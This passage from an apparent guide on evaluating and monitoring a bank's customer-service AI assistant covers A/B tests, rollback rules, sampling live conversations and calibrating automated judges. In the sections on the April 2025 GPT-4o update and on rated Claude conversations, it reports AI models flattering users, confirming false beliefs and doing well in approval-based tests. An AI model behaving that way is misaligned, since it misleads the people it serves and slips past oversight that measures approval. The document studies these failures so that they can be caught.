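Of the 7,500 conversations in one arm, only about 150 concern disputes or hardship. If the new version seriously mishandled 1% of those, the arm would contain one or two failures on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. Even two failures could lower the overall resolution rate by less than 0.03 percentage points, while the bank designed the test to detect a fall of two points. They might not lower it at all, since an abandoned dispute can count as resolved.

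A larger experiment isn't a good solution. To detect a rise in the serious failure rate from 1% to 2%, with the same power and significance, the bank would need about 2,300 high-risk conversations in each arm. Collecting them would take 12 days even if half of all customers got the new version, and somebody would have to judge every conversation correctly. If the rate really had doubled, the new version would have failed about 23 more people than the current one by the end. The bank should look for these faults in scenarios and replays, where it can run thousands of disputes without hurting anyone, and have staff read the high-risk conversations during the live stages.

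### How well Nubank's offline scores predicted live results

The bank could do less live testing if replay and other offline tests reliably predicted what customers would experience. Gupta and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether they do, from five agents that Nubank compared with earlier versions in live A/B tests. To measure satisfaction, they asked customers straight after a conversation how likely they were to recommend the company. The resulting *transactional Net Promoter Score* is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics. *Self-service* is the share of requests resolved without staff.

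| Agent | Change in satisfaction (points) | Change in self-service (points) | Satisfaction below expert staff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | 23.6 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | 10 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | 7.1 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | 6.2 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | 1.1 |

An agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff, but self-service should then fall. In card delivery, satisfaction and self-service both rose sharply from a low starting point. Much of the gain may come from new tools, because the first version could only search help pages and transfer the customer, while later versions could track a card and send a replacement. Nubank attributes the small fall in self-service for product explanation to temporary failures of requests to the model, which offline tests of the replies would be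 unlikely to reveal.

The evidence on whether offline results predict live satisfaction comes only from the card-delivery agent. For versions 0 to 10, Gupta and colleagues plotted the change in offline failures against the change in live satisfaction, both relative to version 0. Versions 8 and 10 cut offline failures by about 20–25 points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. Version 6 barely improved offline, and its satisfaction hardly rose. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

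Ten comparisons with one starting version are a small sample, and later versions tended to add abilities that would improve both scores. Nubank also used the offline scores to discard weak candidates, so nobody learned whether customers would have liked any of them.

Results from the other agents suggest that offline scores are a poor guide to the size of the live gain. In debt management, offline failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of offline failure fell by 15 and 11 points, yet satisfaction rose by 4.5. Nubank used different tests for each agent, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the bank would do better to use offline scores for choosing between versions of the same assistant than for forecasting how customers will respond.

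The gap between the agent and human staff matters most for the bank's hardship journey. The gap was widest in debt management, at 23.6 points, even though debt management had the largest gain of the five. Staff take over conversations that the agent can't handle, so their cases are probably harder, and the gap might be wider if both handled the same cases.

### A release that passed its live test

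In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why checks before release did not stop the update.

Offline tests generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch the model.

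The choice of measures probably helped the fault get through testing. The update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted those ratings. A model trained partly to earn approval would tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI had also tested several changes separately and found each beneficial, but it believes that together they may have caused the problem. The bank should therefore repeat its tests on the exact combination it intends to release.

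The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. Users had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

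A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the fault any sooner, since the early users seemed pleased. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was probably trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgement. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and committed to blocking launches over behavioural concerns even when the figures are good.

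An impression is hard to compare with a percentage, so the bank should turn it into a count. If an experienced disputes handler says that the new version "sounds too sure of itself", the bank should hold the release until staff have reread 200 of its replies beside the current version's and counted the promises in each.

### When to roll back

To *roll back* is to return customers to the previous version. The bank should write down the conditions for this before the release, when nobody yet has weeks of work to defend. It might use these:

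| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A customer sees another customer's data | Software returns everyone to the previous version at once |
| A repayment plan takes effect without staff approval | Software returns everyone to the previous version at once |
| More than 1% of replies fail for 15 minutes | Software returns everyone to the previous version at once |
| Staff confirm one serious error in a dispute or hardship conversation | High-risk journeys return to the previous version within minutes, and the release goes no further until staff know the cause |
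| Unsupported statements rise above the current version's rate by more than chance explains | Everyone returns to the previous version within the hour |
| Resolution is over 5 points lower after 2,000 conversations in each arm | Everyone returns to the previous version within the hour |
| An experienced reviewer objects in writing | The release goes no further until someone has investigated |

If the two versions were equally good, a five-point fall would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 tests, so the bank needn't wait for more data. It shouldn't wait for a diagnosis either. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by Sinch, a communications company, in which 74% of 2,527 senior decision-makers said their company had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch. In 16% of cases, the company withdrew the agent because nobody could work out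 what had gone wrong.

Rollback has to be fast. A fault in 1% of conversations will affect one or two more people if the bank can switch versions in ten minutes, but another 200 if the switch takes 24 hours, as it did at OpenAI. The bank should keep the previous version running until the new one has proved reliable, and practise switching back. It also has to restore the old model together with the system prompt, documents and tool settings it was tested with, because the old model with a new prompt is an untested combination.

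Returning to the old version doesn't undo the new one's mistakes, so staff still have to find the affected customers and correct their cases.

### Who may release

Companies differ on whether a person must approve a change. VentureBeat, a technology outlet, asked about this in three monthly surveys in 2026. According to its *The agent evaluation gap*, the question was whether a company would let an autonomous agent deploy a code or system change based on automated evaluation results, with no human validation.

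Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on respondents whose companies use autonomous agents. The share that already let agents make some production changes without human review, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were preparing to. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

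Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports that the July survey had 108 respondents and the August survey had 140, about 118 of them at companies that use autonomous agents. Both surveys drew on VentureBeat's readers and panel members, who chose to take part, so the figures may not hold for companies in general. The August survey also had more respondents with the final say over AI purchases, but the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. Plumb found no evidence of the cause. The survey question is also narrower than the bank's, because a company could forbid agents to release changes and still release its engineers' changes on test scores alone.

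Among August respondents whose companies test before release, 61% said that at least one AI feature had passed those tests in the past year and then failed a customer. That is a good reason to keep a person involved in the decision when a failure could be serious, but it doesn't mean that someone must approve every change. Fin deploys software about 200 times a day but has run only thousands of experiments in three years, so most of those deployments presumably don't change how its agent behaves.

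The bank could divide the authority like this:

| Change | Who may release it |
|---|---|
| Branch hours copied from the bank's own records | Software, if every automated test passes |
| Wording of replies about ordinary journeys | The assistant's product manager, after a replay and a few days at 1% |
| A new model, or anything that affects disputes or hardship | The product manager and the head of the affected team, after every stage |
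| A looser limit on what a tool can do | The same two people and the compliance team |

Someone other than the person who wrote a change should approve it, but any engineer or disputes supervisor on duty should be able to roll it back at any hour without asking anyone.

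## Choosing which live interactions to review

While a new version serves 1% of customers, staff can read all 200 of its daily conversations. After full release they still have time for only 200 a day, so the bank has to decide what it wants to learn before it picks them:

| Question | Method | At the bank | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant fail? | Random sampling | Software picks conversations by lottery, each with a known chance | Finds few examples of a rare fault |
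| Are there faults nobody has thought of? | Random sampling within groups (*stratified sampling*) | A few conversations from every journey, language and channel | Somebody has to choose the groups |
| Which customers has a severe error harmed? | Signal-triggered sampling | Every complaint about a dispute, and every failed attempt to open a case | Misses any fault that sets off no signal |

Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, or 20 a day. A random daily sample of 200 conversations has about an 18% chance of including at least one with the fault. The bank would need 15 days of these samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then the fault would have affected 300 people.

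Staff can find faulty conversations much faster with a good signal. If 300 conversations a day contain a failed tool call, and these include 12 of the day's 20 faulty conversations, staff who read 100 of the 300 will find four faulty ones on an average day. But they will never find the other eight this way, because those conversations contain no failed tool call.

*AI Evals* recommends exploring widely at first and relying more on signals as a team learns where its product fails. One way to explore is to use software to group traces with similar content and pick some from each group. The guide also recommends including some random traces in every batch, in case there are failures that current signals miss.

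### Why a uniform 1% sample is too slow

The simplest rule is to review 1% of all conversations. That gives the bank 200 a day, but only four of them concern disputes or hardship. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in fewer than 1% of high-risk conversations, staff must review about 300 of them and find no failures, the same bound as in scenario testing. That takes 75 days at four a day. In that time, an assistant with a 1% failure rate would fail in about 300 high-risk conversations, and the bank would probably have changed the prompt or the model.

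If staff instead review 100 high-risk conversations a day, they reach 300 in three days. They can still read 100 others each day, which keeps the daily total at 200, although a dispute takes longer to check than a question about opening hours. The bank is treating high-risk conversations as a *stratum*, a group of interactions that it samples and measures separately.

The precision of the result depends almost entirely on the number of conversations reviewed, and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. A company with 20 million conversations a day would also need to review about 300. The bank should therefore set a number for each stratum instead of a percentage for the whole service. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones each week. That is a reasonable pace for discovering kinds of failure, but finding no failures in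 100 conversations rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

The automated judge's reliability also affects which interactions people should review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the share of human review saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some areas and badly in others. If the bank's judge reliably assesses whether a reply gave the right date but not whether it was kind to someone in arrears, staff should read more of the hardship conversations.

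Software has to sort conversations into strata, and it will misplace some, such as those in which hardship comes up late. If it misses 10% of high-risk conversations, 40 a day end up among the ordinary ones, and a daily sample of 100 ordinary conversations will include one of them about every five days. Reviewers should correct the label when they find a misplaced conversation, and the bank should count these corrections.

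### Weighting by the chance of selection

Once the bank reviews some conversations more heavily than others, it can't simply divide failures by conversations reviewed. Suppose one day's review finds five failures in 100 high-risk conversations and one in 100 others:

| Stratum | Conversations | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Each one represents | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
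| Disputes and hardship | 400 | 100 | 25% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Everything else | 19,600 | 100 | 0.51% | 196 | 1 | 196 |
| Total | 20,000 | 200 | | | 6 | 216 |

The raw rate is six in 200, or 3%. The weighted rate is 216 in 20,000, or 1.08%. The raw rate is nearly three times too high because high-risk conversations make up half of the sample but only 2% of the traffic.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares ways of choosing tests for programming models, gives the general formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

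estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*)

*N* is the total number of conversations, *πᵢ* is the probability of sampling conversation *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that conversation failed and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the reviewed conversations.

The 1.08% estimate is imprecise because 196 of the 216 estimated failures come from a single conversation. A second ordinary failure would have raised the estimate to 2.06%, while a sixth high-risk failure would have raised it only to 1.10%. At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 ordinary conversations is consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. A week of the same results, seven failures in 700, would narrow that range to 0.4% to 2.1%.

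The overall rate is also a poor guide to the high-risk journeys. Their 5% failure rate adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, but means about 20 mishandled disputes and hardship cases a day. The bank should report the two rates separately and use the weighted total only for questions about the whole service.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) gives an example of such a sample, from a study of software that removes signs of race from documents used in criminal charging. A language model had assessed 4,879 documents, and people were to check about 100. The researchers gave each of the 2,081 short documents a 3.8% chance of selection and each of the 2,798 long ones a 0.7% chance, aiming for 80 short and 20 long documents. Because they selected each document independently, they got 78 short and 25 long ones. They later used the selection chances in their estimates.

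The bank can run the same kind of lottery as each conversation ends, without knowing the day's total. The lottery has to include conversations that customers abandoned or that crashed halfway, because otherwise some of the worst failures have no chance of selection. The bank should also store each conversation's chance of selection with its trace, since nobody can reconstruct it after the selection rules change.

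When a supervisor picks a conversation because it looks odd, its probability of selection is unknown, so weighting can't correct for how it was chosen. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, includes some messages drawn at random and others chosen because they seemed likely to depend on something the user had written much earlier. It uses only the random group to calculate rates for the traffic. In that group, 3.4% of messages depended on an earlier conversation, close to the 3.7% found in a separate check of 11,369 messages.

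### Why complaints, ratings and flags can't replace a random portion

A customer who gets the wrong deadline for a dispute has no reason to complain, because the answer looks official. People also differ in how readily they report problems, and some don't know they can. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Anthropic notes that user feedback leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Complaints are therefore a good source of severe cases, and the bank should read every one about a dispute or hardship. But complaints might fall only because the complaint button has moved, even if problems are just as common.

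User ratings can even be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a model to classify which conversations could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its judgements, against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

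Users apparently give low ratings when they recognise harm. A customer who thanks the assistant for a confident but wrong answer about arrears doesn't yet know it is wrong, so has no reason to rate it poorly. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had also done well with the users who tried it.

An automated judge can flag failures that customers don't notice, but it favours the kinds of problems it can already detect. Suppose it flags 500 of the bank's 20,000 daily conversations. Staff read 100 of the flagged conversations and confirm 30 failures, which implies 150 a day. They then read 100 of the 19,500 unflagged conversations and find one failure, which implies another 195 a day. The judge would be missing more than half of the failures, and the bank couldn't have learned this by reviewing only flagged conversations.

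One failure is weak evidence for such a conclusion, and gathering more evidence takes a lot of reading. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used the same design to test software that scans records of AI agents for flaws. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the share of violations the scanner caught had wide margins of error. The bank will probably need to collect unflagged conversations for weeks before it knows how much its judge misses.

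### Whole conversations instead of single replies

The bank's software could pick single replies, which are quicker to read but can lack the context needed to judge them. For example, "I've opened a case for the £240 payment" is a serious error if the customer meant a different payment, and she explained which one she meant three messages earlier. Some harm also builds up gradually. Sharma and colleagues found that in most of the groups of conversations where Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. A reviewer who saw only one reply from the middle might have found it merely too agreeable.

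Sampling replies at random also favours long conversations. A conversation with 20 replies is ten times as likely to be selected as one with two, so customers who give up after a single bad answer rarely appear in the sample. The bank could correct for this with weights, but sampling conversations instead of replies is simpler.

Later errors in a conversation often follow from the first, so reading all six replies in each of 200 conversations doesn't give the bank 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. For conversations of equal length, statisticians divide the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on replies in the same conversation. With six replies and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 replies provide about as much information as 343 independent ones. Ignoring this would make the bank's reported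 margins of error much too narrow. The easiest solution is to give each conversation one overall verdict and note the first reply that went wrong.

For disputes, reviewing even a whole conversation may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to another, so they could rarely tell whether someone later acted on what Claude had written. The bank has the records to follow users across conversations, and might reopen 20 of its randomly chosen high-risk conversations after a month.

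### A weekly sample at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a regular sample that combines several of these ideas. Netflix used a language model to write short explanations of why it recommends a title, usually by comparing the title with something the viewer has watched. In the company's experiments, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. An automated judge checked them against essential criteria and sent failures back for revision up to three times, after which the system dropped any that still failed.

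Each week, people reviewed about 300 explanations from three strata: those served as first written, those served after revision, and those dropped. Reviewing the dropped ones shows whether the judge rejects good work. The researchers oversampled newly added titles, where they expected the judge to go wrong first, and kept the sample design the same so that they could compare weeks. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided.

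During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge never scored more than two standard deviations below the average human rater, even on new titles. These figures gave the company no reason to change anything, but the human readers kept finding problems:

- Some borderline explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently the model had phrased them, whatever the quality of the recommendation.
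- Some compared two stand-up comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural settings.
- Some met every essential criterion and were still confusing or oddly framed.

When a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow. An agreement score can't reveal a gap in those guidelines if the raters and the judge both apply them faithfully.

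The study has limits as a model for the bank. It doesn't report how many explanations were in each stratum or how heavily it oversampled new titles, so readers can't estimate the service's failure rate from its sample. The evidence comes from experiments lasting months, and a bad explanation wastes a viewer's evening at most. Still, the design is easy to adapt. The bank's strata could be replies sent as drafted, replies redrafted after an inline check blocked them, and conversations handed to staff. The bank could also give conversations about a new account type a higher chance of selection for the first month, as long as it weights the results to correct for this.

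### Protecting customers' privacy

An employee who reviews a trace may read about a customer's debts, illness or divorce. Each of the usual privacy protections makes some faults harder to find.

Redaction software can mask names and account numbers before anyone opens the trace. If it also masks both shops in the £240 dispute, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant opened a case for the right payment. Consistent substitutes, such as Shop A and Shop B, avoid this. The software will also miss some sensitive details. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal information mostly failed to pick up sensitive sexual content. "I stopped paying when my wife went into the hospice" is also sensitive, but it contains no name or number to mask. *AI Evals* advises checking the software's output and making sure the edited trace still shows the behaviour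 under review.

The guide recommends using traces from people who have agreed to share them, or asking experts who are already allowed to see the data, over redaction. Customers who agree probably differ from those who refuse, so the bank can't use their conversations to estimate a failure rate for everyone. But its disputes staff already handle these customers' cases and can review a random sample. At six minutes each, reviewing 100 high-risk conversations a day takes ten hours of staff time away from casework.

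Deleting traces early protects customers if someone breaks into the bank's systems, but it also hides harm that takes time to appear. If a repayment plan fails after three months and the bank deletes traces after 30 days, nobody can check what the assistant told the customer. Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty when studying changes over a year. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so they had to rely on conversations that users had rated. The share of worrying conversations rose, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models, the users or who leaves ratings. The bank could keep its random sample of 200 conversations a day, 1% of the total, for longer than the rest and under tighter access controls. Any legal minimum for keeping logs would still apply.

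### When the bank may not store a conversation

Some business customers may forbid the bank to log their chats. If they account for 5% of conversations and the failure rate in the rest is 1%, the overall rate could be from 0.95% to 5.95%. Reading more of the other 95% won't narrow that range. The bank can run a judge during the conversation and keep only the verdict, but then nobody can check it. The bank can also write scenarios that resemble these customers' requests, and when one of these customers complains, ask permission to keep that conversation.

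The bank's own traces are separate from any copies its model supplier keeps. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company stores no prompts or replies for customers with zero data retention once it has processed a request, and its staff can't review them. The bank could still log the conversations itself. But the supplier is less able to detect misuse, because some serious risks show only across several interactions, while OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examine each one alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

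Anthropic initially required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models. It has since announced a system that lets business customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, to be rolled out in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, some customers can use zero retention, but only for internal applications, so the bank's customer assistant would probably not qualify.

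### Aggregate analysis

The bank can also look for patterns without anyone reading individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Anthropic's tool Clio does this. A small model extracts a short description of each chat, and software groups similar descriptions. Another model summarises each group, and a third grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio also removes groups with few chats or users, such as those with fewer than 50 chats.

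The main advantage is scale. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to analyze 1.5 million conversations from one week and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Staff who read a random 200 conversations a day would find about one of these a week. The study first ran a quick filter, which missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

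However, the minimum group size is a serious problem for the bank's high-risk journeys. A fault that affects four disputes a day takes 13 days to fill a group of 50. Even then, reviewers will see the fault only if the descriptions mention it. "Customer disputes a card payment" fits equally well whether the assistant opened the right case or the wrong one. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that summaries did not always match the underlying conversations, and a reviewer who can't open the traces can't catch these mismatches.

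The method also does not guarantee privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes Clio's protections as heuristic, meaning they rely on sensible rules rather than a mathematical proof. *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker who inserts specially written conversations can make a summary leak information from another user's chat.

Differential privacy provably limits how much the published result can change when one protected contribution, such as one person's data, is added or removed. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes one such system, which adds random noise to the size of each group before deciding which groups to keep. By design, a fault that has affected only one or two customers can barely influence the result. The bank can use aggregate analysis to spot a growing topic, such as a sudden rise in questions about joint accounts, and then draw a random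 sample of those conversations for its disputes staff to read.

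## Scoring the sampled interactions

The bank's staff read 200 sampled conversations a day, while an automated judge can score all 20,000. Both make mistakes, so the bank has to know how often each is wrong before it relies on a failure rate from either. The work runs in a cycle:

1. Staff read traces without a checklist and note what went wrong.
2. They group the notes into kinds of failure and write a yes-or-no criterion for each.
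3. Several people label conversations independently.
4. Engineers build a judge for each criterion that ordinary code can't check.
5. Experts audit a sample of the labels, and the bank compares both the judge and the reviewers with the audited ones.
6. The bank corrects whatever was wrong (a label, a criterion or the judge) and starts again.

### From open notes to criteria

Staff can read live conversations the same way testers read failed scenarios. *AI Evals* advises them to write down anything that makes the product less useful, even when the model isn't to blame, and to work out the cause later. If a customer asks how her dispute is going and the assistant has no tool to look it up, staff should note the problem even though a new prompt wouldn't fix it. A language model can propose groups for the notes, but a person should check them. If customers complain of "lag" and the model files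 this under "performance issues", the team may miss that replies are slow.

Each group becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the assistant give the answer date shown in the disputes system?" The guide recommends this over a score from 1 to 5 because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure. Several narrow questions can still capture partial success, such as a reply that gives the right payment and date but omits the frozen card.

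The criteria should also separate the agent's mistakes from gaps in the bank's documents, so that it is clear who has to fix each failure. Luo and Gao measure the two separately at Meta, as model-capability failures and knowledge failures, and one conversation can contain both.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers should label the same conversations separately before discussing them, because discussion hides where the criterion was unclear. They then look at the cases they disagree on, rewrite the criterion and relabel any conversations the change affects. If they still disagree, one expert decides and records the reason.

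The raw share of matching labels is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each fail five of 100 conversations and have only one of those in common. They agree on 92 of the 100. But two people who each failed five at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

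Two reviewers can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong. If the disputes team shortened its answer period last month and neither reviewer knows, both will pass every reply that gives the old deadline. Agreement can also fall while labels improve. Luo and Gao point out that this happens when reviewers who used to pass nearly everything start noticing failures, because they don't all notice the same ones at first.

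Automated judges also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged 84 items that one classifier had gotten wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation is that the wording of a criterion leads every judge to the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would not correct.

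### Blind review, escalation and hidden tests

In Meta's procedure, the judge and a reviewer score each sampled conversation separately, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict, so it can't influence the first label. If they agree, the label stands. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

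Sending disagreements to a stronger reviewer adds little work. Suppose 4% of the bank's high-risk conversations contain a failure, and its judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. Among the 100 high-risk conversations that staff read each day, a reviewer who made no mistakes would disagree with the judge on about six. A failure that both the judge and the staff reviewer miss never reaches the stronger reviewer, so the bank should also have experts audit some of the conversations on which the two agree.

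Meta also puts conversations with settled labels into the reviewers' queue without telling them, much as the bank could plant wrong repayment plans to test the staff who approve them. According to Luo and Gao, tests against settled labels every two weeks led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. Investigating poor results raised the share of failed conversations detected on one product from 58% to 80%, and the share of knowledge failures detected on another from 24% to 81%. These gains came from repairs after something had gone wrong, so they don't show what the tests would achieve in general.

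### Building a judge

*AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, because a judge told to find every error is hard to align with human labels. Each judge should get only the parts of the trace it needs. A judge that looks for promised refunds needs only the messages, while one that checks for the wrong payment also needs the account lookup and the case record.

The guide suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples per judge, split into three sets. Engineers can put examples from the training set (10–20% of the total) in the judge's prompt. They use the development set (40–45%) to find where the judge disagrees with the labels and improve the prompt, and keep the rest for one final test. Each round of changes fits the judge more closely to the development set, so only the untouched set gives a fair result. That result is still rough, since if the test set contains 40 failures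 and the judge catches 32, the measured 80% is consistent with a true rate from 64% to 91%.

A judge can be almost useless without anyone noticing. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a judge in live use in a telecoms deployment had a kappa of 0.04 with human labels. Better prompts raised this to at most 0.37, while a different model reached 0.72. The comparison of models used only 96 examples, and the researchers wrote the labels themselves.

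High average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on difficult cases. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were right about 96% of the time overall, but individual models scored only about 57–70% on ambiguous items. The bank's conversations about hardship probably include more ambiguous cases than its conversations about opening hours.

### The net detection rate and the corrected failure rate

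Three figures describe how well a judge, or a person, detects failures:

- The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of good conversations that it flags by mistake.
- The *net detection rate* (NDR) is TPR − FPR. Statisticians also call it Youden's *J*.

A perfect judge has a net detection rate of 1. The rate is 0 if a judge flags good and bad conversations equally often, which makes its verdicts uninformative. The rate is negative if the judge flags good conversations more often than bad ones.

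Let *p* be the true failure rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of everything else, so the rate it reports is

observed rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + NDR × *p*.

Solving for *p* gives the corrected failure rate:

*p* = (observed rate − FPR) / NDR.

If the bank's judge flags 8% of high-risk conversations, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4%. One day's 400 high-risk conversations show why the uncorrected rate is twice as high:

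| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 12.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Good conversations | 19.2 | 364.8 | 384 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

Good conversations are so much more common than failures that even a small false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The judge's errors also make changes in the failure rate look smaller than they are. If the bank halved its failure rate to 2%, the observed rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%.

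Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the net detection rate. This judge classifies about 94% of conversations correctly, but a judge that passed every conversation would classify about 96% correctly without catching any that should fail.

The correction is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the bank measured the 5% rate on only 100 good conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 7.7%. At 8%, it would be zero, and above that the formula gives a negative number.

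### Meta's audits

Luo and Gao give the fullest published account of a judge's net detection rate in live use among the sources here. Meta audited a panel of judges repeatedly against independently reviewed labels from live traffic:

| What the judges had to detect | Initial audit | Second audit | Third audit | Final audit | People assisted by the judge, at the final audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
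| Model-capability failures | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Missing business knowledge | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

The panel detected model-capability failures no better than chance, so Meta could have learned nothing from any trend in its scores for them. It had been in use for over a year before the first audit. Meta's reviewers found it helpful, and measurements of its individual parts looked acceptable, but the people working alongside it had been making up for its errors.

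By the final audit, the judges did better than the assisted reviewers on missing knowledge but worse on model capability. Software may be better suited than people to checking whether a fact appears in a business's records. But neither difference has a margin of error, and the judges' lead on missing knowledge may not last.

Meta also compared the judge alone, people alone and both together on whether the agent had completed the customer's task. In this table, precision is the share of conversations marked as completed that really were, and recall is the share of completed tasks marked as such:

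| Agent and reviewer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Agent A, people | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Agent A, combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, people | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

Combined review scored best on every measure for both agents. Luo and Gao reported no margins of error or significance tests, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

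A separate series followed one agent in one locale for about four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 on model capability and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three other measures, while the human reviewers' rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Over the next ten weeks, no rate changed by more than 0.05 except the judge's rate on missing knowledge, which fell by 0.07, about two fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers' work was perfect.

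Meta had no comparison group. During those months it changed the guidelines, the judges, the reviewers' training and the audit sample, so nobody can say which change helped or how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The bank can learn most from the initial audit, because it didn't need a comparison group to show that the judge was failing.

### Adding a few trusted labels to many cheap ones

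A corrected rate needs a margin of error that covers the judge's measured error rates as well as the sample it scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one. Written for failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / NDR².

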